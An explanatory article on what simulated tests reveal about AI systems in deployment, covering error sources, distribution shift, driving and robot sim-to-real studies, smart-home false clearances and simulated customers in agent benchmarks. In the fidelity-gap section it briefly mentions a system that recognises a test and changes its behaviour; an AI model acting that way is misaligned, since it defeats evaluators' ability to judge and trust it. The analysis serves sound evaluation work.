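# What simulated tests can and cannot predict about AI systems in deployment

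## What does a simulated test measure?

Simulated testing means running an AI system in an artificial or replayed environment instead of the one where people will use it. The environment may be a physics engine that moves a virtual robot arm, a language model that plays a customer, a set of old conversations that a new chatbot continues, or a record of past prices on which a trading program places imaginary orders. Developers test this way because testing in the real environment is slow, expensive or dangerous. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on real roads to show with statistical confidence that automated cars cause no more deaths than human drivers. A change to the software may require new evidence. A simulator can repeat a rare and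 dangerous situation as often as the tester likes without hurting anyone.

A simulated test measures how a system behaves inside the simulator. How much a developer can learn from the result about the system's behavior in deployment depends on what the test includes.

### The parts of a test

A simulated test has four parts: the system, a set of situations that each occur with some frequency, rules that determine what happens when the system acts, and a score that sorts outcomes into successes and failures. For a self-driving car, these might be the driving software, a collection of traffic scenes, a model of how vehicles and pedestrians move, and the requirement that the car hit nobody.

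Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, put this formally. A disturbance x is something the environment does to the system, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, and it has a probability p(x). A function f turns the disturbance into a course of events f(x), and a safety property ψ separates acceptable courses from unacceptable ones. The probability of failure is then

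P(fail) = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}],

which is the average over situations drawn from p, counting 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the tester changes p or f, the probability changes, although the system is the same as before.

*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) studied neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. Two of them, X-VLA and π0.5, succeed about 98% of the time on a set of simulated tasks in which a robot picks up a named object. In six of the ten tasks, the object sits in the same spot in all 50 starting positions. Ide and colleagues moved it by 4 to 12 centimetres and kept only the placements where a third model succeeded at least 75% of the time, as evidence that the robot could do the task from there. X-VLA's success rate fell to 22.1%, while π0.5's was 89.5%. The original scores were accurate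 for the original positions but didn't show this difference of 67 percentage points at other positions on the same table.

### Where the error comes from

Suppose the tester sorts situations into types. Let w(s) be the share of type s in the test, and r(s) the rate at which the system fails in that type under the simulator's rules. Let w′(s) and r′(s) be the same quantities in deployment. The test estimates one sum, and the developer wants another:

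- rate in the test = Σ w(s) · r(s)
- rate in deployment = Σ w′(s) · r′(s)

Four errors can separate the number on the test report from the number the developer wants.

**Too few runs** give an imprecise estimate of how often a system fails under the test's conditions. If the true failure rate is 2%, 500 runs will produce ten failures on average, but seven or thirteen would not be unusual. More runs reduce this error but not the other three.

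A test has **the wrong mix of situations** when the shares w and w′ differ, for example if the test contains mostly easy requests and real users bring harder ones.

A **fidelity gap** occurs when the same system, in the same situation, produces a different outcome in deployment than in the simulated test, so r and r′ differ. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a roadside detector for cars that was trained on images from a game engine. It did very well on other images from that engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture. A system that recognises a test and changes its behaviour also produces a fidelity gap.

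**Feedback.** Using the system alters the conditions it works in, so w′ changes after release. In an example from the same textbook chapter, a lender finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay and applicants in sneakers default. Once the lender starts deciding by footwear, everyone wears Oxfords, though they are no more likely to repay than before.

An example with invented figures illustrates how large these errors can be. A customer-service chatbot fails on 1% of routine requests in both simulation and deployment, and on 11% of hard requests in simulation.

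| Condition | Routine / hard requests | Failure rate on hard requests | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated test | 90 / 10 | 11% | 2.0% |
| With the mix found in deployment | 70 / 30 | 11% | 4.0% |
| With real consequences as well | 70 / 30 | 15% | 5.2% |
| After users respond | 60 / 40 | 15% | 6.6% |

The first line is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11%, and the others are calculated the same way. In the last line, users have found the chatbot useful and started bringing it more of their difficult problems. If the tester made only 500 runs and happened to see seven failures, they would report a rate of 1.4%. The shortfall of 5.2 percentage points would then consist of 0.6 from too few runs, 2.0 from the wrong mix, 1.2 from the fidelity gap and 1.4 from feedback.

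Those shares depend on the order of the steps. If we correct the hard-case failure rate before the mix, the total rises from 2.0% to 2.4% and then to 5.2%, so the fidelity gap accounts for only 0.4 points and the mix for 2.8. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) makes the same point about medical language models, that a sum of separate contributions is approximate and is useful for ranking the assumptions that most need checking.

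Errors can also cancel. If hard requests failed only about 4.3% of the time, the 70/30 mix would give 2.0%, and the test would look perfect despite two errors. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had unreleased OpenAI models answer the latest message in real past conversations, and used the results to forecast how often the models would misbehave. They measured the error from an outdated mix of conversations separately from the error of the replay environment, and report that the two can partly offset each other. One accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that a simulator is faithful. Their method also produces only one reply per conversation, so it may miss how users and the model adapt to each other.

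### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between testing and deployment in what situations arise, how often they arise or what consequences they have. Statisticians classify shifts by what changes and what stays fixed. Here, x is the input a system receives and y is the correct answer or outcome.

Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes but the relation P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a program that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs may be given cartoons, which look different even though the correct label for a cat is still "cat".

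In label shift, the frequency of outcomes, P(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(x | y), stays the same. During an epidemic, for example, more patients have the disease, but it causes the same symptoms as before. P(y | x) also changes, as the table of definitions in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows, so the same cough is now more likely to indicate the disease.

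In concept shift, the relation between input and outcome, P(y | x), changes because the concept itself has changed. For example, Americans use different words for a soft drink in different regions, so the correct translation depends on the region.

The two kinds of shift need different remedies. A tester who knows how often each type of situation occurs in deployment can correct for a shift in inputs without new runs, by weighting each result by its situation's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in the test. In the chatbot example, routine results get a weight of 70/90 and hard ones 30/10, which raises the estimate from 2.0% to 4.0%. But this works only if every type of situation occurs in the test. Weighting results from 50 identical object positions could not have revealed X-VLA's failures a few centimetres away. Concept shift is a bigger problem because no system can be robust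 to arbitrary changes in the relation between input and outcome. The tester has to collect new observations from the real setting.

### Fixed recordings and closed loops

Rules that simulate the consequences of a system's actions are hard to build, and many tests omit them. For example, a tester may play a driving system a fixed recording of sensor data from a human driver's trip, then compare the path the system plans with the path the human took. Driving researchers call this open-loop evaluation. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change the input it receives next. If it steers half a metre too far left, the next image shows the road from that position, and the system has to recover.

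*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists accumulating errors, interaction with other road users, and recovery as things a fixed recording cannot measure. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that a recording exposes the software only to states an expert driver reached, not to those its own driving would lead to. Comparison with a single recorded path also penalizes good alternatives, such as waiting when the human driver went ahead.

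How much this matters depends on the score. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for driving systems that were tested both ways. Across seven systems, the distance between planned and recorded path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop driving score, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A useful measure would have a correlation close to −1, because smaller errors should go with better driving. The system with the smallest path error had the second-lowest driving score. A newer open-loop score, based on whether the planned path would hit something, leave the road or make too little progress, had a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. However, one very cautious system ranked third on this score and fifth in the closed-loop test, which penalized slow driving. Eight systems is a small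 sample, and the closed-loop score also comes from a simulator, so the study does not show how either kind of test relates to driving on real roads.

A closed-loop test does not capture feedback as defined above, because each run covers only one trip or conversation and feedback develops over a whole deployment. For example, pedestrians who learn that automated cars always stop may start to cross more boldly. A simulator that draws every run from the same mix of starting conditions will not include that change unless someone builds it in.

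### False clearances and false alarms

A tester can isolate the fidelity gap by running paired trials, which put the same system through the same situation once in simulation and once in reality. A false clearance is a pass in simulation followed by a failure of the same property in reality, and it lets a real defect through to users. Lambertenghi and colleagues speak of "false confidence". A false alarm is a failure in simulation that does not occur in reality, and it wastes engineers' time on a defect of the simulator.

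In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) tested five robot control systems on 45 table layouts each, first in a simulated copy of a cheap robot arm's workspace and then on the physical arm. His counts give the following results.

| | Succeeded on the real arm | Failed on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded in simulation | 69 | 57 |
| Failed in simulation | 10 | 89 |

Of the 126 simulated successes, 57 (45%) were false clearances. Some happened because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, and the arm knocked it out of place.

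### Ranking, rate and limit

The simulator ranked all five systems in the correct order, even though those trials seem to count against simulation. Whether a simulated test is good enough depends on the claim it has to support, and people commonly make three claims of increasing strength.

The weakest claim a simulated test can support is that one system is better than another. A ranking can still be right when the errors are large, as long as they shift every system's score in the same direction. Hickok's simulator overstated every system's success rate by 9 to 31 percentage points but ranked the systems correctly. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two robot control systems across nine combinations of scene and task. The simulation identified the better one in eight of them, although its success rates were off by 31 points on average. Both studies are small, and a ranking can be wrong when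 an error affects one system more than another. Ide and colleagues found such a case in a benchmark whose software had added camera and position codes to the end of most written instructions. One model led another by 36.5 points with the codes but trailed it by 12.4 without them.

The claim that a system fails at a particular rate is stronger than a ranking, because a ranking can be derived from accurate rates but not the reverse. For a rate, the mix and the consequences have to be right in absolute terms, because an error common to all systems no longer cancels out. Williams and colleagues therefore check first whether a forecast got the direction of change right and then how close the rate was, and they call the closeness of the rate "the most ambitious measure of success".

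The strongest claim is that failures will stay below a stated limit. It has to hold against all four errors together, including any that nobody has measured. A developer who promised that the chatbot in the example would fail in fewer than 3% of requests would have passed the simulated test at 2.0% and broken the promise at 6.6%, and a million more simulated runs would not have changed either outcome. A very low limit is also hard to test because it requires so many runs. Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it entirely, while a service that handles 100 million can expect about ten such failures. Kaur (2026), writing from a security company's research group, likewise argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result is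 weaker evidence the rarer the harm, and that a test needs representative inputs and success that extends beyond the particular test items, as well as enough trials.

Hickok advises readers to treat simulated success rates as an upper bound on real ones. This fits his results because his simulator overestimated the success rates of all five systems, but a simulator harsher than deployment would underestimate them. Even when the advice holds, it gives only a minimum for the real failure rate, and a safety claim requires an upper bound on that rate.

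## How closely do simulated results match physical trials?

Robot researchers often run paired simulated and physical trials. They usually test whether a simulator ranks competing programs correctly, and less often whether a particular pass or failure in simulation would also occur in reality. Simulators have predicted rankings much better than individual results.

### Measuring agreement between rankings

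The programs that choose the robot's movements are called policies. Researchers run several policies in the simulator and on the robot, which gives two success rates for each. They usually report one or both of the following numbers.

Pearson correlation, written r, measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. If xᵢ is the simulated score of policy i, yᵢ is its real score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all policies, then

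r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²].

The Pearson correlation is 1 when all the points lie on a rising line and 0 when the scores have no linear relation. It can be 1 even when every simulated score is far below the physical score, because the points can lie on any rising line.

Mean Maximum Rank Violation, or MMRV, measures how serious a simulator's ranking mistakes are. The developers of SIMPLER, a set of simulated robot tests, introduced it in 2024. For each policy, take all the pairs it forms with other policies that the simulation orders wrongly, and find the largest difference in real score among them. If there are no such pairs, the value is zero. MMRV is the average of these values over the N policies:

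MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ| · 1[simulation orders i and j wrongly].

A simulator gets a low MMRV if it ranks two almost equally good policies in the wrong order, and a high MMRV if it ranks a bad policy above a good one. In an invented example, three policies succeed in 80%, 70% and 40% of real trials.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 80% | 70% | 40% | | |
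| Simulator that halves every score | 40% | 35% | 20% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Simulator that swaps A and B | 60% | 65% | 30% | 0.93 | 0.067 |
| Simulator that swaps B and C | 60% | 30% | 40% | 0.42 | 0.20 |

When the simulator swaps A and B, whose real scores differ by 10 points, the largest violation is 0.10 for A, 0.10 for B and 0 for C, so the average is 0.067. Swapping B and C instead would triple the average, because their real scores differ by 30 points. The simulator that halves every score has an average violation of 0 and a correlation of 1. The simulator that swaps A and B still has a correlation of 0.93, even though a developer who relied on it would choose the wrong policy.

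*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) popularised testing simulators by the correlation between simulated and real results. The researchers built a virtual copy of a laboratory from a 3D scan and ran nine navigation programs both in the copy and on a small wheeled robot in the real room. With the simulator settings from a 2019 navigation competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. The simulated robot slid along a wall when it hit one, and some programs had learned in simulation to take shortcuts this way, which didn't work on the real robot. After the researchers changed the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.844.

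The sliding weakened the correlation so much because it helped some programs more than others. A correlation depends on both the simulator and the programs tested. Programs that had never trained in that simulator could not have learned to exploit the sliding, so the same simulator might have ranked them accurately.

### Correlations for robot arms in 2026

Recent studies of robot arms report much higher correlations. Several teams now build the simulator from images of the workspace, so that the virtual scene resembles the robot's camera view. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima et al., 2026) reconstructs a tabletop from a short video and runs the same policies on the copy and on the real table, with the objects in matching positions. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong et al., 2026) also starts from a video, and includes tasks with several steps or two arms. *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen et al., 2026) starts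 from a panoramic image and generates variants of the room and the objects to test policies in scenes absent from the training data.

Other teams replace the physics engine with a world model, a neural network that generates the next camera image from the previous images and the robot's latest movement. The policy receives the generated image and chooses another movement, and the cycle repeats. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a world model to repeat RoboArena, a large benchmark of physical robot trials. They had eight policies continue from the opening images of RoboArena trials for 30 seconds at a time. A language model that can interpret images then scored the 4,186 resulting videos.

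| Study | Policies | Trials | Pearson correlation | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues | 3 on each of 2 tasks | 15 per policy and task | 0.98 and 0.99 | MMRV 0 on both tasks |
| Ranawaka and colleagues | 5 on each of 4 tasks, 3 on each of 3 harder tasks | not compared here | 0.911 on average | MMRV 0.018 |
| Lu and colleagues | 4, each at 4 levels of difficulty | 100 simulated and 20 real per policy, task and level | 0.91 | |
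| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | 4,186 simulated | 0.989 | rank correlation 0.970 |

Rank correlation is the Pearson correlation of the two lists of ranks, so it ignores the size of the differences in score.

These numbers depend partly on how the researchers score a trial. A world model makes its own mistakes, such as letting an object vanish from the robot's grip, and a scorer who recorded only success or failure would count them as the policy's failures. Jeon and colleagues therefore had the language model award up to five points for progress on the task and told it to look out for such mistakes. When trials were scored only as success or failure, the rank correlation fell from 0.970 to 0.922. Ranawaka and colleagues likewise raised their average correlation to 0.95 by scoring the steps of a task separately, because one difficult step can otherwise decide the whole result.

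How closely simulated results match physical trials depends heavily on the simulator. When Ranawaka and colleagues ran the same policies in PolaRiS, an earlier simulator that also reconstructs real scenes, the average correlation with physical results was more than 0.59 lower than in their own simulator. PolaRiS does better if the policies first get a little training on its images, but the researchers skipped this step for both simulators.

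*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three established simulators with a real robot arm, using the same five policies and nine tasks. The experiments changed one aspect of the scene at a time, and the correlation between simulated and real scores varied widely.

| What changed | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting and image quality | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
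| Position of objects | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 0.81 | no test | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.79 |

VLA-Arena ranked the five policies in the same order as the physical trials when the wording of the instruction changed. When the lighting and image quality changed, its rank correlation with the physical trials was zero, and the policy that did best on the real arm came fourth in simulation. A developer who had validated this simulator only on instruction changes would have had no warning that its rankings were unreliable under poor lighting.

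Developers also use simulators to find out what a policy is bad at. The study measured this with a sensitivity score for each kind of change:

sensitivity = (best success rate − success rate under this change) / (best success rate − worst success rate).

Scores range from 0 for the change that harms a policy's performance least to 1 for the change that harms it most. On the real robot arm, the average scores were 1.00 for unfamiliar objects, 0.68 for new positions, 0.24 for new wording and 0.01 for altered images. REALM ranked the four changes in the same order. VLA-Arena gave new positions a score of 1.00 and unfamiliar objects 0.30, so a developer relying on it would have worked on the wrong weakness. Each real score is based on about 45 trials, five for each of nine tasks, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

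The study also gave the policies some training in REALM before testing them there, which raised the average correlation from 0.785 to 0.878. This training gets a policy used to the simulator's graphics, so unfamiliar images no longer cause failures that would not happen on the robot. But the developer is then testing an adapted copy of the policy. According to the study, a policy given too much of this training may memorise particular movements, and the test would not show how badly it handles new situations.

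### What a high correlation leaves open

Sato and colleagues' correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 are each based on only three policies. If simulated and real scores were independent and normally distributed, three policies would still produce a correlation of at least 0.98 about 6% of the time, and the simulation would rank them correctly one time in six. Such close agreement is far less likely to occur by chance with the eight policies in RoboWorld.

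A correlation also depends on how much the policies differ. Suppose each simulated score equals the real score plus an independent error. Let s be the standard deviation of the real scores across policies and e the standard deviation of the errors. The correlation will then be about

r = s / √(s² + e²).

With errors of 5 percentage points, a group of policies that ranges from very poor to excellent (for example, s = 25 points) gives a correlation of 0.98. A group of similar policies (s = 5 points) gives 0.71 with the same simulator and errors. Sato and colleagues trained one of their three policies from scratch to cover a wider range of performance. That is a sensible way to check whether simulated results separate good policies from bad ones, but it also makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

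Developers often have to choose between similar policies, such as this month's version and last month's. If the new version is really 3 points better, a simulator with independent errors of 5 points will rank the two correctly only about 66% of the time. If it is 30 points better, the simulator will almost always rank them correctly, but the published correlation of 0.98 would be the same in both cases.

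Simulated success rates can correlate with real ones and still be consistently too high or too low. Sato and colleagues' simulator gave success rates 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones, or one or two trials out of 15, except for one policy that did equally badly in both settings. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) compared four types of policy at several stages of training, with 20 matched starting positions per task. Their world model's scores tended to be slightly too high on three of four tasks. Hickok's simulator overestimated success rates by 9 to 31 points. Because the direction of the error varies, no general correction can turn a simulated rate into a real one. A developer needs real trials of the system in question, which statistical methods can combine with the simulated ones to give an interval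 for the real rate.

Averages can hide much larger errors. Lu and colleagues calculated their correlation of 0.91 from scores averaged over three tasks. One of the policies, SmolVLA, had almost the same average in simulation and on the robot when both the scene and the objects were new:

| Task | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 40% | 55% |
| Open a microwave | 44% | 75% |
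| Fold a cloth | 38% | 5% |
| Average | 41% | 45% |

The detailed results cover 48 combinations of policy, task and difficulty, in which simulated and real success rates differ by 17 points on average. Averaging the scores over tasks reduces the typical difference to 8 points. Some of the difference is due to chance, because each real rate comes from only 20 trials. But chance can hardly explain why the simulated rate was too high in all 16 combinations that involved folding cloth.

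Lu and colleagues' results contain exceptions to their claim that simulation consistently preserved the ranking of the policies. On the microwave task in familiar conditions, a policy called ACT came first in simulation with a 91% success rate but third on the robot with 90%, behind two policies that never failed. The simulated and physical tests may also have used different versions of each policy, since the paper describes 100 training examples per task for the simulated tests and 50 for the physical ones. If so, the differences in results reflect training as well as the simulator.

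A correlation from one setting is also weak evidence about another. Jeon and colleagues edited the opening images of their trials to look like a mine, a spacecraft or a nuclear facility, and still found a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard. They conclude that the method could help evaluate policies before physical deployment in such places. But the leaderboard comes from trials in the original rooms, so the experiment shows only that a new backdrop hardly changed the simulated ranking. Nobody ran the policies in a real mine to see whether the real ranking would also stay the same. Wang and colleagues' comparison is similarly limited, because they took all starting positions from the range their world model had seen in training.

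### One small car in four set-ups

Hickok's simulator produced the correct ranking but gave the wrong result for many individual trials. A ranking pools many trials, but an engineer who wants to know whether a car will avoid an obstacle needs the individual result to be right.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) studied how such errors arise by replacing the parts of a simulation with real ones, step by step. The experiments used a small self-driving car with a camera and a depth sensor, and a virtual copy of the car and its track.

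| Set-up | Movement of the car | Sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop (full simulation) | simulated | simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | real | simulated |
| Mixed reality | real | real, with simulated objects added |
| Real world | real | real |

In the vehicle-in-the-loop set-up, the physical car drives around a room while motion-capture cameras track it. The simulator places the virtual car at the same position and generates sensor data for that viewpoint. The driving software responds to this simulated data instead of data from the real room. Mixed reality keeps the car's own sensor data and adds only selected virtual objects, such as obstacles.

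The researchers tested two kinds of driving software. The end-to-end system is a single neural network, trained on 50 laps with the real car, that turns camera images into driving commands. The modular system locates obstacles with the depth sensor, plans a path around them and sends it to a controller.

Both systems had to stay in lane and avoid two obstacles. In the easy scenario, the obstacles were on straight stretches where the car had time to react. In the hard scenario, one was in a bend and the other just after the bend. Another scenario used a different track in a larger room with a busier background. The table shows the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

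| Scenario | Driving system | Full simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | End-to-end | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy | Modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard | End-to-end | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard | Modular | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room | End-to-end | 0 of 3 | no test | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
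| New room | Modular | 0 of 3 | no test | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In the hard scenario, full simulation was wrong about both systems. It gave false alarms for the end-to-end system, which failed every simulated run but no real ones. It gave false clearances for the modular system, which failed no simulated runs but four of eight real ones. A developer who relied on full simulation would have rejected the end-to-end system and kept the modular one, despite its crashes in real runs.

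In the new room, the end-to-end system failed all three real runs but passed all three simulated ones. The simulator had underestimated this system's performance in the earlier room and overestimated it in the new one, so even a correction made specifically for this system would have failed when the room changed.

None of the six rows had failures in both full simulation and the real world. The totals don't show this mismatch. Across all six rows, 5 of 29 runs (17%) failed in full simulation and 7 of 29 (24%) failed with the real car, which looks like fair agreement for such small numbers.

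#### Tracing the failures to perception

The researchers could remove the modular system's perception step because it is separate. They instead gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles and repeated the hard scenario eight times in full simulation and eight times in reality. No run failed in either setting, and the typical distance between simulated and real paths shrank from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres. The planner and controller could therefore handle the scenario, and the failures in the real trials came from detecting obstacles too late. This problem did not appear in full simulation because the virtual depth sensor supplied ideal data.

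The end-to-end system has no separate perception step to remove, but comparing its images suggests a similar explanation. On a standard measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical, simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones and mixed-reality images scored 0.93. The network had learned from real images, so the simulator's unfamiliar graphics probably caused the false alarms. In the new room, the real images were unfamiliar to the network. The researchers suggest that the simulated tests missed this change because the simulator's visuals stayed the same.

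The simulator also got the car's movement wrong. Given the same commands, the simulated car travelled 30% farther than the real one, and its left turns had a radius 45% too small. The vehicle-in-the-loop set-up removed almost all of this error by using the real car. But the end-to-end system still failed all five runs of the hard scenario, and the modular system failed only two of eight, at a different obstacle from the one it hit in reality. Better physics alone would have done little to make the test results match the physical trials, while using real sensor data in mixed reality made every failure count agree with them.

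The study is small. If the modular system had the same failure rate in simulation and in reality, a split as uneven as 0 of 8 and 4 of 8 would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the end-to-end system in the hard scenario, where that chance is below 1%. The car was a scale model, which doesn't reproduce the suspension or weight distribution of a full-size car, and it drove on two indoor tracks with no other traffic. The simulator's graphics were also not fully realistic, which may have exaggerated the perception errors. The researchers expect similar problems with full-size vehicles and industrial simulators, though to a different degree.

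Mixed reality needs a physical car, a suitable space and precise tracking, so it loses much of the speed and low cost of simulation. The virtual objects also fit the real image less well at a distance. With two obstacles, the real and virtual outlines overlapped by 75% at 40 centimetres but only 29% at 160 centimetres.

To find out why a simulated test gave the wrong result, researchers have to compare simulated and physical sensor data, vehicle movement and driving outcomes in the same experiment. In a 2026 survey of 235 driving studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues found that researchers rarely measure several of these together. A match in one doesn't establish a match in the others. For example, a study may find that simulated images closely resemble real ones without checking whether a car would brake at the same moment in response to both.

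### When to read the result

A verdict can also be wrong because the simulator and the real world differ in what happens between a command and its effect. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, studied this in smart homes, where AI agents switch lights and appliances on and off. They define false clearance risk as

P(failure in reality | pass in simulation).

This number is easier to interpret alongside the system's overall failure rate. In Hickok's trials, 65% of all real runs failed, compared with 45% of those that had passed in simulation and 90% of those that had failed in simulation. A simulated pass was therefore informative, but far from a guarantee. A simulator that passes everything will still have a low false clearance risk if the systems it tests rarely fail. For this reason, Zhan and colleagues treat each estimate as valid only for the conditions that produced it.

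Researchers ran matching commands in SimuHome, a smart-home simulator, and on real lights filmed by a camera. All 240 light trials passed in the simulator, but the camera recorded 42 failures (17.5%) on the real lights, each shorter than a second. A tester who waited for the lights to settle before checking would have missed all of them.

In a pilot experiment, the number of failures depended on the definition of success. In each of 30 trials, the software switched a light and checked the result after a set delay. If success meant that the system had reported the command complete by then, all 30 trials failed. If it meant that the camera showed the light in the right state, five failed, all of which were commands to switch the light off, checked after 0.1 seconds. If the tester waited for the light to settle, none failed. SimuHome reports a related effect inside its simulator, where waiting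 three seconds before the check raised one agent's success rate at changing the lights from 44% to 62%.

A lamp that goes out a fraction of a second late harms nobody, so 17.5% is not a rate of dangerous malfunctions. Zhan and colleagues chose lights so they could study the problem safely. The delay matters when an agent's next action depends on the check, or when the device is a heater that is still on while the agent treats it as switched off.

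Real devices can also report their state incorrectly. When someone switched on a television without using the smart-home software, the software continued to show it as off, in two cases for around 160 seconds or longer. A door sensor recorded 85 changes instead of 40 when the researchers opened and closed a door 20 times. A paired trial that relied on such reports could count a false clearance as agreement. Zhan and colleagues therefore used a camera as an independent check, and tested before each session whether it could distinguish the light's two states. They discarded some sessions because dusk or bright midday light made this impossible, and counted missing evidence as an abstention instead of a pass.

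The false clearances were partly predictable from the kind of check, the direction of switching and the chain of devices. For each combination, the researchers counted the simulated passes (n) and how many of them failed in reality (k), and estimated the risk of failure as (k + ½)/(n + 1). Five failures in five passes give an estimate of 92%, and no failures in 25 passes give 2%. They fixed these estimates before the final trials, which included a chain they had not yet tested physically, in which a door sensor switches on lamps. In all eleven sessions, the estimates predicted failures better than a baseline that ignored what was being checked. A modest number of physical trials can therefore show which kinds of simulated pass to distrust, at least among similar devices, but repeated trials in one home are weak evidence about other homes.

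Only physical measurements exposed the errors that SimuHome shared with a second smart-home simulator, S5-HES. Zhan and colleagues replayed the light commands in S5-HES, and the results matched SimuHome's in every case that both could run. Both simulators treat switching a light as instantaneous, so their results would match however slowly the real light responded, and the match is not evidence that either is right.

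## Do simulated users behave like real users?

Tests of chat agents have to simulate people as well as software, and developers usually have a language model play the user. Several research teams have checked this method by giving the same tasks to real people. Simulated users tend to be more polite and forthcoming than real ones, and agents' success rates often differ between the two groups.

### How a language model plays the customer

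τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. Each conversation involves two language models. One is the agent under test, which has company policies to follow and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or bookings. The other plays the customer, and its instructions describe a goal that the agent cannot see. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size, backlit keyboard with clicky switches, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat.

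After the conversation, software checks whether the database matches the one correct final state. It also searches the agent's messages for any information the customer was supposed to receive. The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

The result also depends on the simulated customer. If the customer forgets to mention the condition about the keyboard, the agent can do everything the customer asked and still fail. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. Across the 115 shop tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer model may have seen the benchmark during training, which could explain part of the difference. A developer who switched simulators between testing two versions of an agent could mistake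 a nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

### The same tasks with people in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the shop tasks. They had first run each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and picked three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five, so the average simulated success rate was 50%.

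With American participants the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, which looks close to 50%. The errors at individual levels were much larger and partly cancelled out. On the tasks the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On the tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it managed only 39.0%. The researchers summarise such errors as an average gap:

gap = Σ wᵢ · |hᵢ − sᵢ|

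Here hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with human and simulated customers at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. The gap was 15.1 percentage points for the American participants.

Chance probably accounts for some of the error on the hardest tasks. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs about one time in three, so some of these tasks were easier than they looked. The shortfall on the 60% tasks is harder to explain by chance. GPT-4o averaged about 68% over all shop tasks, so repeating the simulation would be more likely to raise the rate on these tasks than to lower it. But each level contains only three tasks, so one unusual task could shift its result considerably.

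The simulated customer also represented some groups better than others. The table shows participants aged 18 to 34, with about 40 in each group.

| Participants | Average gap (points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

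The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two American dialects was. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the lower rate comes from only 22 people. The study recruited White speakers of the first dialect and Black speakers of the second, so it cannot fully separate dialect from other differences between the groups.

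A test with one standard simulated customer produces a single success rate, so it cannot reveal such disparities. Telling the simulator to play someone from a particular country did not reliably reduce the gap. An Indian name and home city reduced it by 7.9 points for Indian participants, but a Kenyan name and home city increased it by 8.6 points for Kenyan participants.

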